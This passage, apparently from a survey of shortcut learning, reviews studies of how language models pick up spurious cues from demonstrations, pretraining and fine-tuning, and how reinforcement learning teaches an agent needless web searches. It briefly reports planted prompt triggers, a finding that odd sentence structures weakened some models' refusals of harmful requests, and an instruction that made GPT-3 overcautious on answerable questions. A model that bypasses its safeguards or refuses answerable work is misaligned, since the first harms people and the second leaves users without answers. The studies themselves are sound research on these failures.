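In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he earns the $5. The expected value of this bet is

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so it was a bad decision that happened to turn out well. The demonstrations don't include a case like this. In all ten, people win when the expected value is positive and lose when it is negative, so the answers fit two rules. One is to judge the decision by its expected value, and the other is to judge it by the result. The two rules disagree on every test question.

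A model that guesses would get half of these questions right, and a model that always goes by the result would get none. Small models scored about 50%, probably because they could not follow either rule. Models whose training took more than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored below 50%. These models had learned the wrong rule from the demonstrations. Human checkers agreed with the answer to every question they were given, so bad labels do not explain the low scores.

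Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. Google's PaLM models also first got worse with size and then improved. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a capable enough model can work out the intended task from the instructions and rely less on the examples. The wording helps here because it asks whether David made the right decision, not whether he was lucky. In the Bayesian account, when demonstrations are ambiguous, the model's prior determines which rule it follows, and GPT-4's prior presumably favored expected value. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence about tasks whose wording makes the intended rule less clear.

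### Planted words and sentences

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested how easily models learn a meaningless pattern from a prompt. They took four demonstrations of a task, such as classifying film reviews, and added a trigger to the end of each one that had a particular label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test examples with the other label. A model that ignored the trigger would do as well on these examples as it did without the trigger.

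The table shows results for Meta's OPT models, averaged over three sentiment datasets and one dataset of offensive social media posts.

| Model size | Accuracy without triggers (%) | Points lost with a word | Points lost with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

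Adding triggers only to the demonstrations changed the OPT models' accuracy on three of the datasets by less than 5 points, and adding them only to the test examples changed it by less than 4. Most of the loss in accuracy must therefore come from the link between trigger and label.

Tang and colleagues give mixed evidence for their conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in the prompt. With a word as the trigger, only the largest OPT model lost clearly more accuracy than the others. With a sentence as the trigger, size made little difference, and on product reviews the largest model lost the least. Larger models also lost less when the task was to find the name of a film's director and the trigger marked an actor instead. On that task, with a word as the trigger, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 6.6 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 15.6. GPT-2 base,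 the smallest model in the study, lost very little with the word trigger, but its accuracy on the unaltered reviews was already near chance and could not fall much further.

A single demonstration can be enough to create the shortcut. In a prompt with eight, putting the trigger in one lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Choosing demonstrations that worked well on ordinary examples did not prevent the problem. Writing style also worked as a trigger, for example when the demonstrations with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible. Style is a more realistic risk than a stray word because texts from different sources often differ in both style and typical label.

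### Length

Text length can also easily correlate with the labels by accident, as it does in SNLI and MNLI. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models learn this correlation from a prompt. They used five open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets, including HANS and the English part of PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and those with one label were among the shortest examples in the dataset while those with the other were among the longest.

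The models became less accurate on test examples whose length differed from that of the demonstrations with the same label. For example, if the entailment demonstrations were short, the models recognized entailment less accurately in long examples. Keeping the weights fixed did not prevent this length bias, which also appeared when the same models were fine-tuned on 200 examples chosen in this way.

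The bias generally appeared at about eight demonstrations and grew as the number rose to 32. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that their trigger sentence did less damage with eight demonstrations than with two. This may be because a model can detect a repeated sentence from one or two examples but needs several to detect a difference in average length. On HANS, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce the bias, and larger differences had larger effects. Across OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the bias did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

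Demonstrations can also correct a bias learned in fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji gave 16 randomly chosen demonstrations to a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned a length bias in fine-tuning, and the demonstrations counteracted the bias. Demonstrations with the opposite pattern worked less well, because the model learned the opposite bias from them. Counterexamples seem to help most when the prompt also includes examples that fit the original pattern.

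### Which of two patterns a model prefers

The experiments with triggers and length show that models can learn an irrelevant pattern, but not which pattern a model uses when more than one fits the examples. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this with prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, for example, every review labeled 1 was a positive film review, and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The label the model gives to a positive restaurant review shows which of the two it is using.

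Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, and the test used 1,200 examples on which the two features disagreed. If f(x) is the model's answer to example x and h(x) is the answer that feature h implies, the model's accuracy on h is

accuracy on h = (number of test examples with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test examples)

When there are two labels and the two features always indicate different ones, the model's accuracies on the two features add up to 100%. A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference between the features.

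The researchers tested the original GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which had also been through instruction tuning. Both strongly preferred sentiment to most other features of a review, including its length and whether it ended in an exclamation mark. In a dataset of online comments, neither had a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and features such as which religion it mentioned. The two models differed on MNLI. The table shows how often, in percent, each followed another feature when that feature conflicted with the correct entailment label.

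| Competing feature | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

When the demonstrations fit both word overlap and entailment, GPT-3's predictions usually followed word overlap. This weakens the argument for prompting, because most small samples of MNLI contain no strong evidence against the overlap rule. Text-davinci-002's predictions usually followed entailment, but they still followed overlap on about two in five examples where the two conflicted. Si, Friedman and colleagues think instruction tuning may have exposed that model to similar tasks. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

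They then tried four ways to make the models use the intended feature: replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "positive" and "negative", adding an instruction that described the feature, adding a short explanation to each demonstration, and replacing half of the demonstrations with counterexamples to the competing feature. The next table shows how often the models followed the intended feature, averaged over the NLI, question-answering and toxicity tests.

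| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Half counterexamples | 52.4 | 68.5 |

Instructions worked best for text-davinci-002 and barely helped GPT-3. The counterexamples had surprisingly little effect. In the two-rule calculation, eight counterexamples would be enough to determine which rule is correct under almost any prior, but GPT-3 still followed the wrong feature almost half the time.

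The researchers also tried to steer the models toward the competing features, with results that depended on the feature. Instructing text-davinci-002 to classify MNLI pairs as government text or fiction raised its use of genre by 42 points, but instructing it to use word overlap lowered its use of overlap by about 4 points. Genre is easy to describe and concerns what a text is about, while overlap and length have little to do with meaning. Users may therefore find it hard to correct a model's reliance on such features with a prompt.

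### Ordinary MNLI demonstrations

Comparing a model's HANS scores with and without ordinary demonstrations is the most direct test of whether the demonstrations bring back the overlap shortcut. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) as part of Shortcut Suite, a set of tests for six kinds of shortcut. Their few-shot prompts contained three random MNLI pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also tried demonstrations from the challenge data. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in percent on each kind of test pair.

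| Test pairs | No demonstrations | Demonstrations from MNLI | Demonstrations from the challenge data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 56.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 69.5 | 93.3 | 86.3 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 83.8 | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 58.6 | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 58.3 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 67.5 | 96.7 | 82.3 |
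| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.0 |

Three ordinary demonstrations improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MNLI but cut its accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples from 83.8% to 38.7%. Demonstrations from the challenge data raised accuracy on the counterexamples to 90.3%.

The MNLI demonstrations also raised accuracy on the pairs where the shortcuts work, because the model answered "entailment" much more often. Each part of HANS has equal numbers of pairs where the shortcuts work and pairs where they fail, so this gain partly offset the loss on the second kind. Overall accuracy fell from about 77% to 66% on the lexical overlap part, but by only about 1 point on each of the other two, where the demonstrations changed which mistakes the model made more than how many. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs, and the examples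 may have overcorrected for this.

The demonstrations probably did not teach the model the overlap rule, since at MNLI's rate only about 2% of random three-pair prompts would contain a pair with complete overlap. More likely, the examples made the model rely more on an association it already had. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that shortcuts from pretraining matter more than what the examples can teach. They point out that even demonstrations from the challenge data left the model slightly worse on the subsequence and constituent counterexamples than no demonstrations. But those demonstrations improved accuracy on all three parts of HANS when the counterexamples are counted together with the pairs where the overlap rule gives the correct answer.

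#### Why GPT-3 seemed unharmed

These results seem to conflict with the 2022 study in which Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 sixteen MNLI demonstrations and found a gap of only 2.3 points between its MNLI and HANS scores. Part of the explanation is that they averaged over all of HANS. By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 63% without demonstrations and 59% with the MNLI ones. Its gap with MNLI demonstrations was about 3 points, almost the same as GPT-3's, even though it got fewer than a quarter of the counterexamples right.

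GPT-3 got 96.9% of the lexical overlap counterexamples right with MNLI demonstrations in its prompt, so it clearly did not suffer the same damage there. It was a different version of the model and saw 16 examples instead of three. The larger number may have helped, because a larger random sample is less likely to have badly unbalanced labels. Si and colleagues' main result compares GPT-3 with smaller fine-tuned models, so it cannot show whether GPT-3 would have done better or worse without the demonstrations.

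GPT-3.5 Turbo did not match GPT-3's good result on PAWS. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo eight demonstrations from QQP. It scored 81.5% on QQP and 42.9% on the Quora part of PAWS, a gap of nearly 39 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-3. A large model given few-shot prompts can therefore show a gap almost as big as that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.

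Choosing demonstrations that resemble the new input often raises accuracy on ordinary tests, but it can widen the gap between ordinary and challenge-set accuracy. With random demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71.9% on SNLI and averaged 61.4% on seven NLI challenge sets. When He and colleagues used sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, to pick the most similar examples for each input, the scores were 75.0% and 58.1%. As with a nearest-neighbor method, a pair with high word overlap will tend to retrieve similar pairs, most of them entailments. Results also varied by method and model. Choosing a set of examples that together covered the whole input raised the challenge-set average of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model, from 57.2% to 59.7%, but it raised SNLI accuracy by much more.

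Adding explanations to the demonstrations worked better. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the explanations after seeing a few written by people. With these in the prompt, its average on the NLI challenge sets rose from 61.4% to 69.8%, and its PAWS score rose from 42.9% to 54.0%. The content of the explanations mattered, since the model did worse with explanations shuffled to no longer match their examples than with none.

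### Demonstrations combined with chain-of-thought

Yuan and colleagues also ran each model with step-by-step reasoning. In the few-shot version, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for the three MNLI demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on the HANS counterexamples, averaged over the three shortcuts.

| Model | Direct answer, no demonstrations | Direct answer, MNLI demonstrations | Reasoning, no demonstrations | Reasoning, MNLI demonstrations |
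|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.8 | 23.8 | 57.3 | 50.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 43.1 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 16.3 | 24.3 | 57.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 37.3 | 56.0 | 40.7 | 38.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 27.3 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 13.7 |

When the models answered directly, the MNLI demonstrations lowered accuracy on the counterexamples for five of the eight models. Llama 2 Chat 70B and ChatGLM3 6B were the most extreme cases, answering "entailment" to nearly everything. The demonstrations had little effect on GPT-4 and helped the two smaller Llama models. When the models reasoned first, the demonstrations lowered accuracy for seven of the eight, although GPT-4 lost less than half a point.

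Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. It did so for some models, and it restored much of the accuracy that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat 70B had lost when given demonstrations. But when the prompt contained MNLI demonstrations, reasoning raised accuracy on the counterexamples for four models and lowered it for the other four. Some of the gains were also offset by losses on the other HANS pairs. Without demonstrations, reasoning raised Llama 2 Chat 13B's accuracy on the counterexamples by 41 points but lowered its accuracy on the other pairs by about 43. The model had become less inclined to answer "entailment" and was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

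Sometimes a model's reasoning shows the subsequence shortcut, in which the model wrongly treats a run of words from the premise as a complete statement. One premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended them. Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis restated the same idea and that the two sentences were "syntactically identical". In another case, a model inferred from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" that the judge knew the lawyer.

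All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Yuan and colleagues also tested the newer Llama 3 models, but only without demonstrations. The 70-billion-parameter version got 11.1% of the constituent counterexamples right when it answered directly. With reasoning, it got 71.6% right, but its accuracy on the pairs where that shortcut gives the right answer fell from 83.9% to 48.5%. Its overall accuracy on that part of HANS rose from about 48% to 60%.

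### The balance and order of the demonstrations

Balancing the examples in a prompt might keep them from misleading the model. Si and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with two datasets about social stereotypes. In WinoBias, each sentence mentions two people by their occupations, and the model has to say which of them a pronoun refers to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype in half of the sentences and contradicts it in the other half. The dataset has an easier type of sentence, which the model can resolve from grammar alone, and a harder type that requires knowledge of the world.

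The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on the harder sentences with 16 demonstrations. The balanced prompt had equal numbers of harder and easier sentences, and equal numbers that fit and contradicted the stereotypes. The other two prompts used only harder sentences, which all fit the stereotypes in one prompt and all contradicted them in the other.

| Demonstrations | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences that contradict it | Gap |
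|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| All contradict the stereotype | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |

The one-sided demonstrations widened the gap from 8.1 to 51.0 points, even though all their answers were correct. Demonstrations that all contradicted the stereotypes reversed the gap, but they did not raise accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences above the balanced prompt's 81.1%. As with length, a model can learn the opposite shortcut from a prompt that contains only counterexamples.

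The order of the examples in the balanced prompt also affected the gap. It was 8.1 points with the examples in random order, 13.2 with the stereotypical examples last, and 21.0 with the counter-stereotypical examples last. The 21.0 result is strange if models simply copy the most recent pattern, because ending with counter-stereotypical examples should then have reduced the gap.

In Repetitive Algebra, another contest task that McKenzie and colleagues describe, some models do seem to copy the most recent answer. The prompt contains nine simple equations whose solution is 39, then one whose solution is 35. The model must then solve a final equation, whose solution is again 39. In the published example, this equation repeats an earlier one with a different letter. Larger versions of GPT-3 and of models from Anthropic and DeepMind did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they favored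 35, the most recent answer. PaLM improved with size, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

The other stereotype dataset, BBQ, has questions about people from different social groups. Some are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text does not contain enough information. Others are clear, and the right answer is one of the people. The next table shows GPT-3's accuracy in percent. All rows except the first use eight demonstrations.

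| Prompt | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 60.5 | 43.2 |
| Balanced | 96.8 | 76.0 |
| Ambiguous questions, all answered "unknown" | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| Ambiguous questions, all answered with the stereotype | 2.6 | 97.3 |
| Ambiguous questions, all answered against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 |
| Stereotyped answers plus an instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 |

GPT-3 answered "unknown" to most of the clear questions when every demonstration had that answer, and it almost never answered "unknown" to any question when every demonstration named a person. Unlike the WinoBias demonstrations, the last two sets have wrong answers, because nothing in an ambiguous question justifies naming anybody.

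In Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-3's bias score on ambiguous questions was 24.7 when the examples in the prompt had stereotyped answers and 23.6 when they had counter-stereotyped ones. A positive score means that the model leans toward stereotypes. The similar scores suggest that the model learned from both prompts to always name a person, and then used its existing associations to decide which one. This explanation is simpler than that of Si and colleagues, who take the results from the two prompts as evidence that GPT-3 picks up biases toward particular groups.

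The instruction told GPT-3 to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when it lacked information. Adding it to the prompt whose examples had stereotyped answers raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 2.6% to 96.6% but lowered it on clear ones from 97.3% to 51.5%. The model became too cautious and failed to answer many questions that the text did answer. The balanced prompt did about as well on the ambiguous questions and much better on the clear ones. Testing this kind of instruction only on ambiguous questions would miss the loss of accuracy on clear ones.

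A prompt is easier to balance than a training set because it contains so few examples, but the user still has to know which feature to balance. A user who balanced the WinoBias demonstrations by gender could still leave a pattern in the length or style of the demonstrations.

### A single wrong demonstration

Demonstrations can also contradict one another, for example when one has the wrong label. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied this with two tasks that models can do only by learning a rule from the prompt: working out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for, and learning what invented words mean. They changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, such as multiplication when all the others used addition.

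In tests of four Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. The size of the drop depended on where the wrong demonstration appeared in the prompt, although its position should not have mattered.

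When the wrong demonstration caused Qwen3-4B to change a correct answer in the arithmetic task to an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong demonstration's rule 81% of the time, compared with 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. A learner that weighed the evidence using the two-rule formulas would hardly be affected by the wrong demonstration. If the two rules start out equally likely, seven demonstrations for one and one for the other would give odds of about 47 million to 1 in favor of the majority rule, even with a 5% allowance for labeling errors.

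Jiao and colleagues studied how the conflict develops inside the models by training simple classifiers to detect each rule from the activations. With one wrong demonstration in the prompt, the classifiers found signs of both rules, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The models began to favor an answer only in the late layers. When the researchers asked for the rule itself and took a prediction from the latest of these layers, the probability was about 39% for the correct rule and about 22% for the wrong one. Without the wrong demonstration, the probabilities were 53% and zero.

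They traced part of the problem to attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier in the text. Some heads in the early and middle layers gave too much weight to demonstrations in certain positions, and some in the late layers sharply reduced their support for the correct rule when the prompt contained a wrong example. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

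These models had no useful prior for the rule, so the prompt probably influenced them more than it would in a familiar task such as NLI. A wrong demonstration also differs from a biased sample in which every label is correct. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that a large majority of good examples will outweigh a bad one. The same sensitivity could be useful if the unusual example were a correctly labeled counterexample to a shortcut, although Jiao and colleagues did not test that.

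## Bias inherited from pretraining and later training

A user who finds a misleading pattern in a prompt can rewrite the prompt, but this doesn't change the weights, which determine how the model turns any text into a prediction. A good prompt may outweigh a biased association in the weights for one question, but the association is still present for the next prompt and for users who don't know about it.

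Brown and colleagues made an exception for correlations inherited from pretraining when they argued for prompting in the GPT-3 paper. Later training can add more associations.

### Common and rare tasks in web text

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect accuracy even on tasks where word frequencies should be irrelevant. They expected models to do better when the task is common in web text, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable too. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

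One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but some are much more common than others. As *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out, this makes it possible to separate a task's difficulty from its frequency in training data. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

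GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others. The prompt always named the shift and included an example sentence with its encoded version, so GPT-4 had the information it needed. When a message with a shift of 8 should have decoded to "But this time, there may also be another reason", GPT-4 wrote "Say what you, think and then be silent."

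The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on this and four other tasks.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3: 76 | Shift of 2: 2 |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76 | From second letters: 3 |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80 | Reverse alphabetical order: 32 |
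| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay": 39 | An invented version that adds "-uv": 13 |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use. Sorting numbers is a useful check because ascending and descending order appear in web text about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

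Frequency does not fully explain GPT-4's performance. A shift of 13 is the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4.

#### Why the probability of the answer matters

Bayes' rule shows how a familiar answer can beat a correct one:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the probability of the answer text, ignoring the question. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer, and P(output) should make no difference. But a model estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, which leaves several answers possible.

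Suppose a model is choosing between two decodings, and the coded letters favor the correct one by 3 to 2. If the wrong decoding is ten times as probable as the correct one as a piece of text, the odds become 3 to 20, and the correct one gets a probability of 13%. If the correct decoding is the one that is ten times as probable, it gets 94%. A model that read the cipher well enough to favor the correct decoding by 10,000 to 1 would choose it in both cases.

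GPT-4's results follow this pattern. On a shift cipher with a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of improbable ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was improbable.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models than common ones, not that rare tasks are impossible. Their main tests used simple prompts without chain-of-thought.

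### Rare in a dataset and rare on the web

Whether prompting handles rare combinations depends on where they are rare. Counterexamples to the overlap shortcut are rare in MNLI, but their sentences are ordinary English. A model's pretraining data probably included many passive sentences like "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the model may be able to identify who paid whom even though MNLI examples seldom require it. Prompting can help here because the model is not fine-tuned on data with MNLI's proportions.

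A cipher with a shift of 2 is rare in the pretraining corpus. Prompting does not correct the imbalances a model learns from web text, which can be as unhelpful as those in MNLI. Fine-tuning may work better here because it can supply many examples of the rare task. This fits Qiu and colleagues' results on CFQ, where fine-tuning PaLM worked far better than prompting it.

The ciphers also resemble SCAN. GPT-4 had learned the alphabet and could shift letters by 1 and by 3, but with a simple prompt it could almost never combine these abilities to shift letters by 2.

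### Reasoning models on the same tasks

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of a task nearly disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

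A difference in difficulty may not show when scores are this close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the message was a probable sentence, but better with 13 when the message was less probable. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even when its accuracy was the same.

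The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward probable text while it writes its reasoning, or that it may prefer lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes behavior that fits the second explanation. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B had to decode messages whose correct decodings were random nonsense. Its reasoning often expressed doubt about its answer because the result did not look like words, and it ran out of space before giving a final answer. The paper also reports results for DeepSeek-R1 on one decoding question, which it got right, and one encoding question, where its intermediate steps were correct but its final answer was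 wrong.

A better prompt can partly make up for a task's rarity. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that works out a general strategy for a task and adds it to the prompt. On ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the prompts explained how to wrap around the alphabet. But for a shift of 10, it made Llama 3.1 405B more accurate and GPT-4o less accurate. None of the models in these cipher tests is newer than early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

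### Links between sentence structure and subject

Training data can also link a topic to a particular sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, which are open and have published training data, on 21,606 statements about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. A statement linking a place to its country read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", while one linking a work to its genre read "X — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with Y".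 Both sentences mean only that X and Y are related, so a model that relied on meaning could complete either one equally well.

The table shows how often, in percent, the instruction-tuned models gave the correct Y. The first number in each cell is for the structure that went with that kind of fact in training, and the second is for a structure from another subject.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
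|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words of the same types | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

With the training wording, using another subject's structure lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points, although the meaning had not changed. Replacing words with their antonyms changed the meaning but had almost no effect on accuracy as long as the structure stayed the same. If the models had only memorized which names go together, they should have done well with both structures. Larger models were no less affected.

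The models relied heavily on structure when a sentence was fluent but usually failed when it was gibberish. Random words lowered accuracy to between 13% and 24% even with the usual structure, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an extreme example.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in existing models, using FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning datasets that phrases each task in a fixed set of ways. For each example, they separated the phrasings that a model answered correctly from those it got wrong, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On a dataset about the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on the first group and 48% on the second. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

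The method would produce some of this gap whatever the cause, because a phrasing that closely resembles an earlier success or failure will probably have the same result. A model that relied on structure should also have done well in the first group's other tests, but OLMo's accuracy there fell to 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. The fine-tuning experiment is therefore the stronger evidence. Shaib and colleagues do not know whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 were trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models. They found that unusual pairings of structure and subject could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the problem can affect safety as well as accuracy.

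### Supervised data behind the prompt

The original argument for few-shot prompting was about models like the first GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. Developers now fine-tune nearly all the models that people prompt, first on instructions paired with good answers and then with reinforcement learning. A user may provide only 16 examples, but the model's weights have already adapted to a large amount of supervised data.

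This data can include the same datasets that made fine-tuning look unreliable. OLMo 2 7B, for example, was trained on FlanV2, which contains E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. When someone prompts OLMo 2 7B with a few NLI examples, the model has already learned from SNLI's crowd-written hypotheses.

Later training can help or harm. Instruction tuning may be why text-davinci-002 relied less on word overlap than the original GPT-3, but some of the patterns that Shuieh and colleagues planted in SFT, DPO and KTO data did severe damage.

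#### Needless searches after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a shortcut that affects what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 math problems, where code helps. The agent received a reward for each correct final answer.

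The researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. They then added the same cue to math problems and measured how much more often the agent searched:

ΔSearch = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

The table shows the search rates in percent on DeepMath, the math dataset that the training problems came from, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

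| Cue | DeepMath, without → with | GSM8K, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 → 22.6 | 0.9 → 40.1 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 9.5 |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 1.8 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 21.3 |

The largest increase was 39.2 points. Agents trained without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when a cue appeared in the test. The prompts contained no biased demonstrations, so the link between cue and search must have come from the weights.

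An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this shortcut, because an agent can make a useless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The opposite experiment produced no clear shortcut. Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as a Python notebook header, to all the math problems in training. When these cues later appeared on factual questions, they increased Python use about as much as they did in agents trained without them.

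The cues were equally one-sided in both experiments, so imbalance in the data cannot explain the difference. The experiments differed in how much the agent learned. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on math problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn to use a tool well before it can link a cue to that tool.

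They also swapped the cues to check whether the programming cues were just weaker. Search-related cues on math problems still did not cause needless use of Python. Programming cues on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue matters too.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. For the instruction about tags, needless searches on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not rise when 70% were. The exact threshold is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. The learning-based explanation also rests on one small model that learned to use one tool and failed to learn another.

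Penalizing unnecessary tool calls removed the shortcut. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was needed, and the reward became

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

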